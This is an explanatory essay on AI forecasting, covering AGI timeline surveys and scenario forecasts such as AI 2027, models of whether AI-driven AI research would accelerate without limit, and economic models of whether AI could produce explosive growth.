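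FRI also asked experts how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. They gave a 35% chance that it would rank with electricity as a technology of the century, 24% that it would rank with agriculture, and 11% that it would reach the top level, alongside the rise of humans. Most therefore expect AI to matter enormously, but few think it likely that AI will change the world as much as an end of history would by 2040.

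### AI 2027 and its grades

Scenario models divide a forecast into several smaller guesses. A group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known example, AI 2027, in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over programming at an imaginary company called OpenBrain, then the rest of the company's research, and the faster research leads to superintelligence by the end of 2027.

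In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, AI 2027 co-author Eli Lifland said that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people something specific to examine. The scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. Lifland expected a superhuman coder in 2030, later than the December 2028 date from the group's model. AI 2027 therefore described one plausible course of events, which its authors never all agreed was the most likely.

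The same people, now the AI Futures Project, publish regular forecasts of a milestone they call the Automated Coder. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In summer 2026 the AI Futures Project added a forecast based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them u times as fast, the improvement over working without it is u − 1. If that improvement doubles every D months and an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of U, the Automated Coder is D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)) months away. Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of five months, a present speed-up of 2 and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder, which gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months.

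The answer depends heavily on the present speed-up, which nobody has measured well:

| Present speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Wait | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | The low end of a METR study | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | A survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 months | Autumn 2027 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. METR thought its own figures were too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it. Anthropic's employees may have given estimates that were too high. The project's full model is more complicated, but it relies on the same kind of estimate.

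The group also made forecasts from company revenue and from METR's time horizons, and all three methods gave similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. One of them, Brendan, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

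These forecasts assume that developers move as fast as technically possible. Several companies held back AI models in 2026, so the milestone could arrive later than forecast even if the forecasting model is right.

AI 2027 makes predictions specific enough for its authors to grade. They estimate that progress has been 70–90% as fast as the scenario predicted. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. They consider the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. The scenario predicted that China's best models would be about six months behind America's, and the actual gap was about seven months.

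But China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, as the scenario predicted it would by mid-2026. The scenario's biggest measured error was on public attention to AI, which grew much less than predicted. Its authors also now think that AI was speeding up research less at the time of publication than they had assumed.

The authors are grading themselves, though they have published the details. A more serious limitation is that the scenario's early chapters mostly continue trends visible in 2025. A forecaster could get 2026 nearly right and still be wrong about the scenario's unusual prediction, that AI research will speed up dramatically once AI does most of it.

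### Dates that came too early

The dates given in several well-known predictions have now arrived. Henry Adams predicted a "straight line to infinity" by 2025. Fisher and Severini recount that he had extended the trend in coal output to human thought. Even if his coal figures were good, they gave him little reason to expect thought to follow the same curve.

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do, but in 1985 there was still much work that only people could do.

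In his 1993 paper, Vinge gave a range of 2005 to 2030, but he also wrote that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, which meant by 2023. Most people would say that 2023 passed without success, but the range has not yet ended, so critics and admirers can cite different dates.

Musk told the New York Times in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2024 he posted that it would "probably" be smarter than any single human the next year. Both statements pointed to 2025, and he later moved the date to 2026.

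Amodei's most testable prediction was about programming. In March 2025, he said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. AI was not writing 90% of the world's code by that September. It had reportedly reached that share at Anthropic by 2026, but Amodei hadn't limited his prediction to his own company. His prediction was too early, though for Anthropic alone the error was small compared with Simon's.

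In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, some from the 1950s. More than a third put its arrival roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The predictions looked much the same whether they came from experts or non-experts, and whether they had already failed or were still open. This suggests that many people were choosing dates close enough to be interesting but too far off to be proved wrong soon.

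AI Impacts' surveys don't fit that pattern. The expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Respondents were most likely reacting to the progress they saw, but they could have overreacted, so the new date may still be wrong.

### Dates that came too late

Until AGI arrives, a list of failed AGI dates will make forecasters look too optimistic, because only the early dates can have failed. Someone who predicted 2090 can't be proven wrong yet, even if AGI arrives next year. A fairer test uses forecasts of smaller milestones whose outcomes are already known, since those forecasts could have proved either too early or too late.

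Experts have mostly underestimated AI progress on recent benchmarks. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems. An earlier FRI study found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks.

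The spring 2026 panel had similar trouble forecasting METR's time horizon at 80% success. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The error was even larger for mathematics. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. Even if AI could have written the novel immediately, that put the mathematics in 2043 at the earliest. OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came a month later.

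Benchmarks may exaggerate this tendency, since developers work harder to raise their scores than anyone works on the untested parts of a job. The record on other milestones is mixed. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks that had been in the AI Impacts surveys since 2016, and in the later surveys the expected dates had moved back for 15 of them. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who made predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, but underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

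Experts have been too pessimistic about other technologies as well. In 1933, as Korinek recalls, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of harnessing nuclear energy as "moonshine", and the first reactor ran nine years later.

### Putting the forecasts together

The table gives the main forecasts with the questions behind them.

| Who and when | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
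| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | A company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI | Mid-2028 |
| Cybernews, 103 researchers, October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029–2031 |
| AI Futures Project's report on the 2025 forecasters | AI is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Metaculus, 2025 | One system passes a set of tests | 2031 |
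| AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| FRI's experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 if before 2100, or about 2057 overall |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

Definitions explain only part of the spread. FRI's definition of AGI doesn't require a body, while AI Impacts' definition requires machines that can do every task, including physical ones. FRI's standard is easier to meet in that respect, yet its experts gave a later date than AI Impacts' respondents did when asked about tasks. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often disagree about when AGI will come.

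Given this record, a precise date from anyone deserves little trust. Someone whose best guess is 2040 should still take seriously that AGI could arrive by 2030 or still not exist by 2065. The FRI panel's forecast is about that wide, with a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance that it comes after 2065 or never.

Any correction to a forecast has to depend on who made it and what kind of event it concerns, because company heads talking about the whole economy have a different record from academics predicting next year's test scores. Simon and Musk predicted events too early, while experts underestimated progress on benchmarks. Adding ten years to every forecast would have made the experts' forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro even worse, and subtracting ten years would have made Simon's prediction worse.

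Sarma and colleagues recommend that people who have to plan without a reliable date decide in advance which events would change their plans. They suggest two events that would count against a distant date: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

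## Would AI that does AI research improve without limit?

If AI took over AI research, progress would speed up at first, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why it might not. Better AI adds to the research effort, but discoveries get harder because the easiest ones are made first. Progress keeps accelerating only if the extra effort outweighs the extra difficulty.

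### The simplest model

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of researchers the same chips can run, so research effort grows in proportion to A.

Two more numbers describe what that effort achieves. The returns to effort, a, determine how much faster software improves when more researchers work on it. If twice as many researchers made progress twice as fast, a would be 1, but it is usually lower because researchers duplicate each other's work. The other number, b, is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^a, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^b, because the remaining problems are harder. With k as a constant, this gives:

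growth rate of A = k × A^(a − b)

Progress speeds up if a exceeds b and slows down if b exceeds a. Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

| a − b | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87% as long | 35 months | Infinitely many doublings by month 46 |
| 0 | Equally long | 5 years | Steady exponential growth |
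| −0.2 | 15% longer | 10 years | Growth continues but keeps slowing |

Even a loop that slows down could change a lot in its first year. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine that software first doubles within a month of full automation and that each later doubling takes 35% longer. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in a year.

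### Why the curve never reaches infinity

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that probably nobody who works on such models expects real AI to become infinitely capable. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but real improvement comes in rounds. People or AI must design, train and test a new AI system before it can help with the next one. If each round takes at least some minimum time, however short, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount of improvement, so the total is also finite.

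The curve could reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shortened quickly enough. If the first took a year and each one after that took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into two years. But if they took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time would grow without limit. In the accelerating case in the table, the sixth doubling takes three months. If training a model also takes three months, progress can keep accelerating only if each new model is more than twice as good as the last.

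Eth and Davidson reply that AI could shorten training too, since better algorithms have made training more efficient in the past. That could keep the acceleration going for longer, but training can't take no time at all. The most plausible course in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* has four phases:

1. AI improves exponentially at the pace of human research.
2. Machines take over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth accelerates.
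3. The rounds can't get any shorter, and growth settles at a much faster exponential pace.
4. AI approaches some ceiling and levels off.

The limit could be the best possible use of silicon chips, the best possible neural network, or what an AI can learn from the available data. Nobody knows how far today's systems are from any of these limits. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore treats the distance to the limits of software as a separate input to its model. An explosion that stopped after a tenfold improvement would be very different from one that stopped after a billionfold improvement, even if the two looked the same at the start.

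### A fixed supply of chips

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, but the simple model assumes that research needs only researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs.

To add this to the model, suppose the supply of chips for experiments is fixed. Doubling the number of AI researchers then multiplies useful research effort by only 2^s, where s is between 0 and 1, because they have to share the same chips. The growth rate becomes k × A^(s × a − b). With a at 1 and b at 0.8, the results are:

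| s | Exponent | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (experiments don't matter) | 0.2 | 87% as long |
| 0.8 | 0 | Equally long |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 23% longer |
| 0 (extra researchers are useless without extra chips) | −0.8 | 74% longer |

A shortage of chips can therefore turn an accelerating loop into a slowing one, even though ideas get harder to find at the same rate in every row. The value of s depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, for example by choosing them more carefully so that fewer are needed. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate s in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

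Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments each year. If the compute needed per experiment fell as fast as the number of researchers grew, s would return to 1. This is a good answer for experiments on small models, but it is weaker for improvements that help only large models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that much past progress came from such improvements. In the extreme case they describe, better algorithms add nothing once they have outpaced the supply of chips for training.

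In reality, companies keep buying chips, and the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. The model with fixed chips therefore tests whether better software could keep accelerating AI progress without more chips. If it couldn't, progress might still accelerate, but only as fast as companies could build factories and power stations.

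### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes that self-improvement would then make it many orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim this extreme needs exceptionally strong evidence.

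Fast growth in the past doesn't show that growth will continue, because fast growth often stops. Thorstad's best example is a 1960 model of world population, which fitted the accelerating growth of the time and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The population curve showed no sign of flattening when the model was made. Anthropic makes a similar inference about AI. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the company considers a stall unlikely because the curves show no sign of flattening.

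Thorstad gives four reasons to expect AI's growth to slow:

- Ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- One slow step can hold up everything else, whether it is part of an algorithm or part of making chips.
- Machines are subject to physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if too much power goes through them.
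- Intelligence may grow more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

Thorstad also criticises the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that more intelligent designers always build proportionately more intelligent machines. Chalmers's evidence was that Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person, helped create the computer, while an average person would have created nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about the thousandth round of improvement.

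### The reply from Forethought

Eth and Davidson accept that ideas get harder to find, but argue that AI could increase the research effort faster than the difficulty grows. They measure this with r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research ever done on it. In the simple model, r corresponds to a divided by b, so a loop accelerates when r is above 1.

The history of computer chips, which Thorstad uses as evidence, shows why falling research productivity doesn't settle whether AI that does AI research would improve without limit. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research productivity fell eighteenfold. Keeping up the pace therefore took about 18 times as much research effort, which is 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of effort still yielded roughly five doublings of transistors. If chips had done their own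 research, with research effort growing in proportion to the number of transistors, progress would have accelerated.

That argument is weakest where it assumes that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power, which Thorstad denies. But his evidence depends partly on the scale used to measure intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that a chess rating is a logarithm of playing strength. A steady rise in a program's rating therefore means exponential growth in its odds of beating a given opponent, and the data don't show which scale is right for intelligence.

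Forethought's model mostly avoids having to define intelligence by counting researchers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher. But this describes an explosion only in the amount of AI labour, and a million copies of a mediocre researcher might still miss an idea that one exceptional researcher would see.

Eth and Davidson conclude from data on several kinds of software that r is probably above 1. But their data can't show that r would stay above 1 through dozens of doublings, and they expect it to fall as software nears its limits. Thorstad's argument is therefore strong against the claim that growth would continue until AI is as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, but much weaker against the possibility of a few years of very rapid progress.

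### What the measured returns imply

Cunningham and colleagues made their own rough estimate of the returns. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so training a model of a given ability takes a third of the computing power it took the year before. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year. The ratio of the two growth rates is about 1, which would put fully automated research almost exactly on the border between speeding up and slowing down.

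People still do much of the research, so whether the loop can sustain itself today also depends on how much a better model raises research productivity. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. To sustain the loop, that gain would have to double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

The real figure appears to be lower than 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers no clear gain in productivity. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, they would have become at least nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough to generate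 a self-sustaining acceleration", although they seem to be getting stronger.

This conclusion is fragile because estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ widely. The next table repeats the calculation with other estimates that the paper lists, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain a year | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
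|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 | 42% |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| Initial training (the paper's choice) | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| All of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| All of training, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But the engineers' fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and research effort has probably grown faster than threefold lately, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

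Another way to check is to look at how companies spend their research budgets. As AI researchers become more useful, a company that spends its research money well will put a larger share of it into running them. The paper's formula, with its rough figures for how many extra copies a better model is worth, implies that the loop would sustain itself once that share reached somewhere between half and all of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues think the share is still low, but no company publishes it.

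### What the companies report about themselves

Most of the evidence on AI's part in AI research comes from the companies, and outsiders can't fully check it.

| The company's own figure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude writes | Low single digits (early 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
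| How often Claude beats human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research | 50% (2025 models) | 64% (April 2026) |
| Daily spending on coding agents by OpenAI's median researcher | About $50 (April 2026) | About $600 (late August 2026) |

The code figure is the least informative, because writing code is only one step in AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic can't review code as fast as Claude produces it, so review is now the bottleneck.

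The 26% figure is more relevant. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic rated its work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. "Leads" means AL4, where Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, and acknowledges that it used its own models to make them. It found no area of research where Claude had reached AL5. The rise from under 1% in six months is still remarkable, even if the exact figures are doubtful.

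OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. A chart in an OpenAI report, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), shows spending on AI agents rising twelvefold, with a jump in late July. Willison guesses that the jump came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The increase shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it is a cost, and if progress didn't speed up to match, it would be evidence of diminishing returns.

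Results from independent tests are less impressive. METR gave six AI models a problem from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that a further 1% speedup takes a person about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that fail. Each model could spend up to $10,000 and started from a version that people had already improved 78 times. The models made only small contributions. This fits *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares AI agents to a robot that quickly picks the apples on low branches but leaves the high ones to people. METR ran the test before GPT-6 Astra came out, and newer models may do better.

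### Whether anyone would notice the start

METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in a year. The analysis by Imas and Garicano suggests that this could be due to more spending on chips and staff rather than to the beginning of an explosion.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the two explanations with a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of AI, and if it is below 1, the effects of each improvement die away. Self-amplification could begin before anyone saw progress accelerate, just as an epidemic can grow while cases are still too few to notice.

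Forecasters have considered a large acceleration possible but unlikely. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power would triple in speed by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor without help. Both forecasts could be right, since an AI might be able to build its successor without doing so any faster than people and AI do together.

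The loop could also accelerate without making AI better at everything. It only requires AI to keep getting better at improving algorithms, and a computer can often test a new algorithm within hours. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It might produce a great deal of new mathematics and software but leave AI little better at running a hospital. It might also lead an AI to discover how to learn on the job, which would soon affect hospitals too.

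## Would economic growth leave its historical range?

Even if AI takes over AI research, the world economy might keep growing at about 3% a year, which doubles output in 23 years. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, which would double output in less than three years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the same threshold but compares each year's output with the highest output of any earlier year, so that recovering from a disaster doesn't count.

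No large economy has come close. China sustained growth of about 10% a year while catching up with richer countries, and reached about 15% in its best years. In a survey that Davidson cites, every economist thought it at least 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the survey showed them growth figures only for the twentieth century and didn't mention AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would expect from AGI.

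### When output can buy workers

An economy can use part of its output to build more machines and factories, but each new machine adds less output than the last if the number of workers doesn't grow. Saving and investing therefore can't sustain growth on their own, and growth in rich countries depends mainly on new ideas.

That changes if machines can do whatever workers do. Korinek writes the new economy as

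Y = A × F(K, L + M)

where Y is output, A is technology, K is ordinary capital, L is human labour and M is machine labour, meaning AI and robots. F is the rule for combining them. Farming societies were short of land and industrial societies are short of labour, but here the economy can build more of everything it needs. Output buys machine workers, who produce more output, which buys more machine workers.

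New ideas strengthen this loop because everybody can use the same idea at once. Two factories can share a design for a solar panel but not a machine. If an economy doubles its factories and workers, it doubles its output with the ideas it already has, and any new ideas raise output further. Davidson argues that growth was driven for thousands of years by a similar loop, in which more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. That would explain why the long acceleration of world output later stopped. AI systems could restart the loop by taking the place of a growing population.

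The loop has to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that American research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen 41-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu draw on that work for their figure of 0.32 for the returns to research. At that value, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity across the economy by about 25%.

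Suppose that doubling every input the economy can build, except research, multiplies output by 2^β. Doubling research as well multiplies output by 2^(β + 0.32). Growth accelerates if output more than doubles, which requires β to be above 0.68. Today the economy can build capital but not people, so β is roughly capital's share of income, about 0.4, and growth doesn't accelerate. If machines could replace all labour, β would be close to 1, and doubling all these inputs would multiply output by about 2.5. Growth could then accelerate even if ideas kept getting harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured.

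Erdil and Besiroglu also work out what would happen to growth without new ideas. They estimate that the computing needed to match one human brain cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that price, growth would pass 30% a year if the world saved at least 20% of its output, as Western countries often have. If matching a brain took ten times as much computing, explosive growth would be unlikely at those prices, but the gap would close in a little over eight years if chip costs halved every two and a half years. The $15,000 excludes robot bodies, and they thought all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million of these AI workers.

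In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. If machines do every task in producing goods while technology keeps improving, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at any given date. If machines also do every task in producing ideas, output in the model becomes infinite on a particular date. Real growth would fall short of that, for the same reasons software can't improve infinitely fast. Both results require machines to do every task, unless people can easily substitute some tasks for others.

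### What happens when most tasks become free

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, tasks are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are worthless without right ones to match. At any value below one, every task is essential. At one or above, the economy could grow without limit by doing more of only some tasks.

Take an economy of many equally important tasks with an elasticity of 0.5. If x is the amount done of each task, output is

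Y = 1 / (average of 1/x)

Set x to 1 for every task, so that output is also 1. Then suppose machines make a share s of the tasks free.

1. The amount done of those tasks becomes enormous, so 1/x falls to zero for each of them.
2. People still do the other tasks, a share of 1 − s, with x equal to 1. The average of 1/x is therefore 1 − s.
3. Output is 1/(1 − s). It doubles if half the tasks become free and rises tenfold if 90% do.
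4. If the freed workers move to the remaining tasks, the same workforce covers only a share 1 − s of the tasks. Each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − s) times as much work, and the average of 1/x falls to (1 − s)².
5. Output is then 1/(1 − s)², which is fourfold at half and a hundredfold at 90%.

A production line works in a similar way. If half the steps take no time, each product takes half as long to make. If the staff from those steps then help with the others, the time halves again.

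The yearly growth this produces depends on how long the change takes. The percentages below are in addition to whatever growth would have happened anyway.

| Share of tasks that become free | Workers stay: total gain | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Workers move: total gain | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2.3% a year | 1.1% | 1.6 times | 4.6% a year | 2.3% |
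| 50% | 2 times | 7.2% | 3.5% | 4 times | 15% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 10 times | 26% | 12% | 100 times | 58% | 26% |
| 99% | 100 times | 58% | 26% | 10,000 times | 151% | 58% |

Growth could be explosive for a decade even if people still did a tenth of the tasks. But the automated work would not be free, because machines need chips, electricity and materials. If AI could never put more than ten times as much work into each task as people do now, even full automation would raise output only tenfold.

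The results also depend heavily on the elasticity. With 90% of tasks free, they are:

| Elasticity | Workers stay | Workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider an elasticity of substitution of 0.45 to 0.87 plausible, based on studies of how easily American companies replace labour with capital. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use 0.3 for substitution between tasks in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Nobody has measured the elasticity in an economy where machines do most of the work, and it could be different there.

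### The last tasks

Automating 90% of tasks brings a very large but limited gain. Once the automated tasks are abundant, doing more of them adds nothing, so growth has to come from people getting better at the remaining tasks or from machines taking over some of those too. Jones and Tonetti suggest a few that people may keep for decades, such as running a kindergarten class or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. If machines could never do the last 5%, the formula for workers who don't switch tasks gives a twentyfold gain at an elasticity of 0.5. After that, growth would fall to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

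Full automation removes this limit. The economy can build a machine for every task, so each year's investment makes the next year's larger.

The last tasks also matter for timing. Suppose machines take over one percentage point of the original tasks every year for a century, and workers stay where they are. The formula gives this extra growth:

| Tasks already free | Extra growth in the next year |
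|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 98% | 100% |

For the first fifty years, growth would look fairly normal, even though automation was proceeding at the same pace as in the years of explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu find the same pattern and conclude that steady progress towards full automation would very probably end in explosive growth. Their conclusion depends on the pace staying steady. The last tasks to be automated may come last because they are the hardest, and if each percentage point of tasks took longer to automate than the one before, explosive growth could be a long way off.

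A huge improvement in one technology can have a modest effect on productivity. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the computers on our desks have 100 million times as many transistors as those of the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times as productive. Jones argues that growth will accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that limit overall output.

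Some weak links might remain even if machines did everything. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 10^11 times as fast since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and can't exceed a limit set by thermodynamics. A superintelligent engineer would face the same limit. Aghion and colleagues also say that AI could overcome the limitations of human researchers without changing what there is to discover.

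Fukuyama's worry about land and energy is a weaker objection to explosive growth, at least for a while. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and buildings cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output has room to grow about a hundredfold even if nobody uses resources more efficiently. But at 30% a year, output would grow that much in less than 18 years. Explosive growth on one planet would therefore have to be brief, or come increasingly from things that need little land or energy.

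### Forecasts for the coming decades

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of work that AI would change by the average saving:

1. AI could do or help with about 20% of the work in the American economy, measured by wages.
2. Within ten years, companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work, which is 4.6% of the total.
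3. AI would cut the labour cost of those tasks by about 27%, and their total cost by about 14%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade, or less than 0.1% a year.

Acemoglu took the savings from experiments with early chatbots and the share of profitable tasks from a study of computer vision. He left out any effect of AI on the pace of discovery. His estimate depends heavily on the inputs. If companies used AI for all of the 20% and it halved their costs, the same method would give 10% over the decade, or about 1% a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year. Neither estimate is about AGI, so Acemoglu's low figure is not evidence of what AGI would do.

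Jones and Tonetti use the history of automation to look further ahead. They estimate that the American private sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since 1950 if no more tasks had been automated after that year. Better machines helped mainly because companies kept finding more tasks for them. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, and in the computer industry the gap was 9.5 points.

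The paper then simulates two futures. If AI continues the pattern of the whole private sector, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that simulation, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

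These numbers are uncertain. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation went half as fast as estimated, the private-sector gap between machines and people could be as small as 0.1 points. The paper is also a draft. A July 2026 blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, gives 13% growth by 2040 for the fast scenario, so the simulations may have changed.

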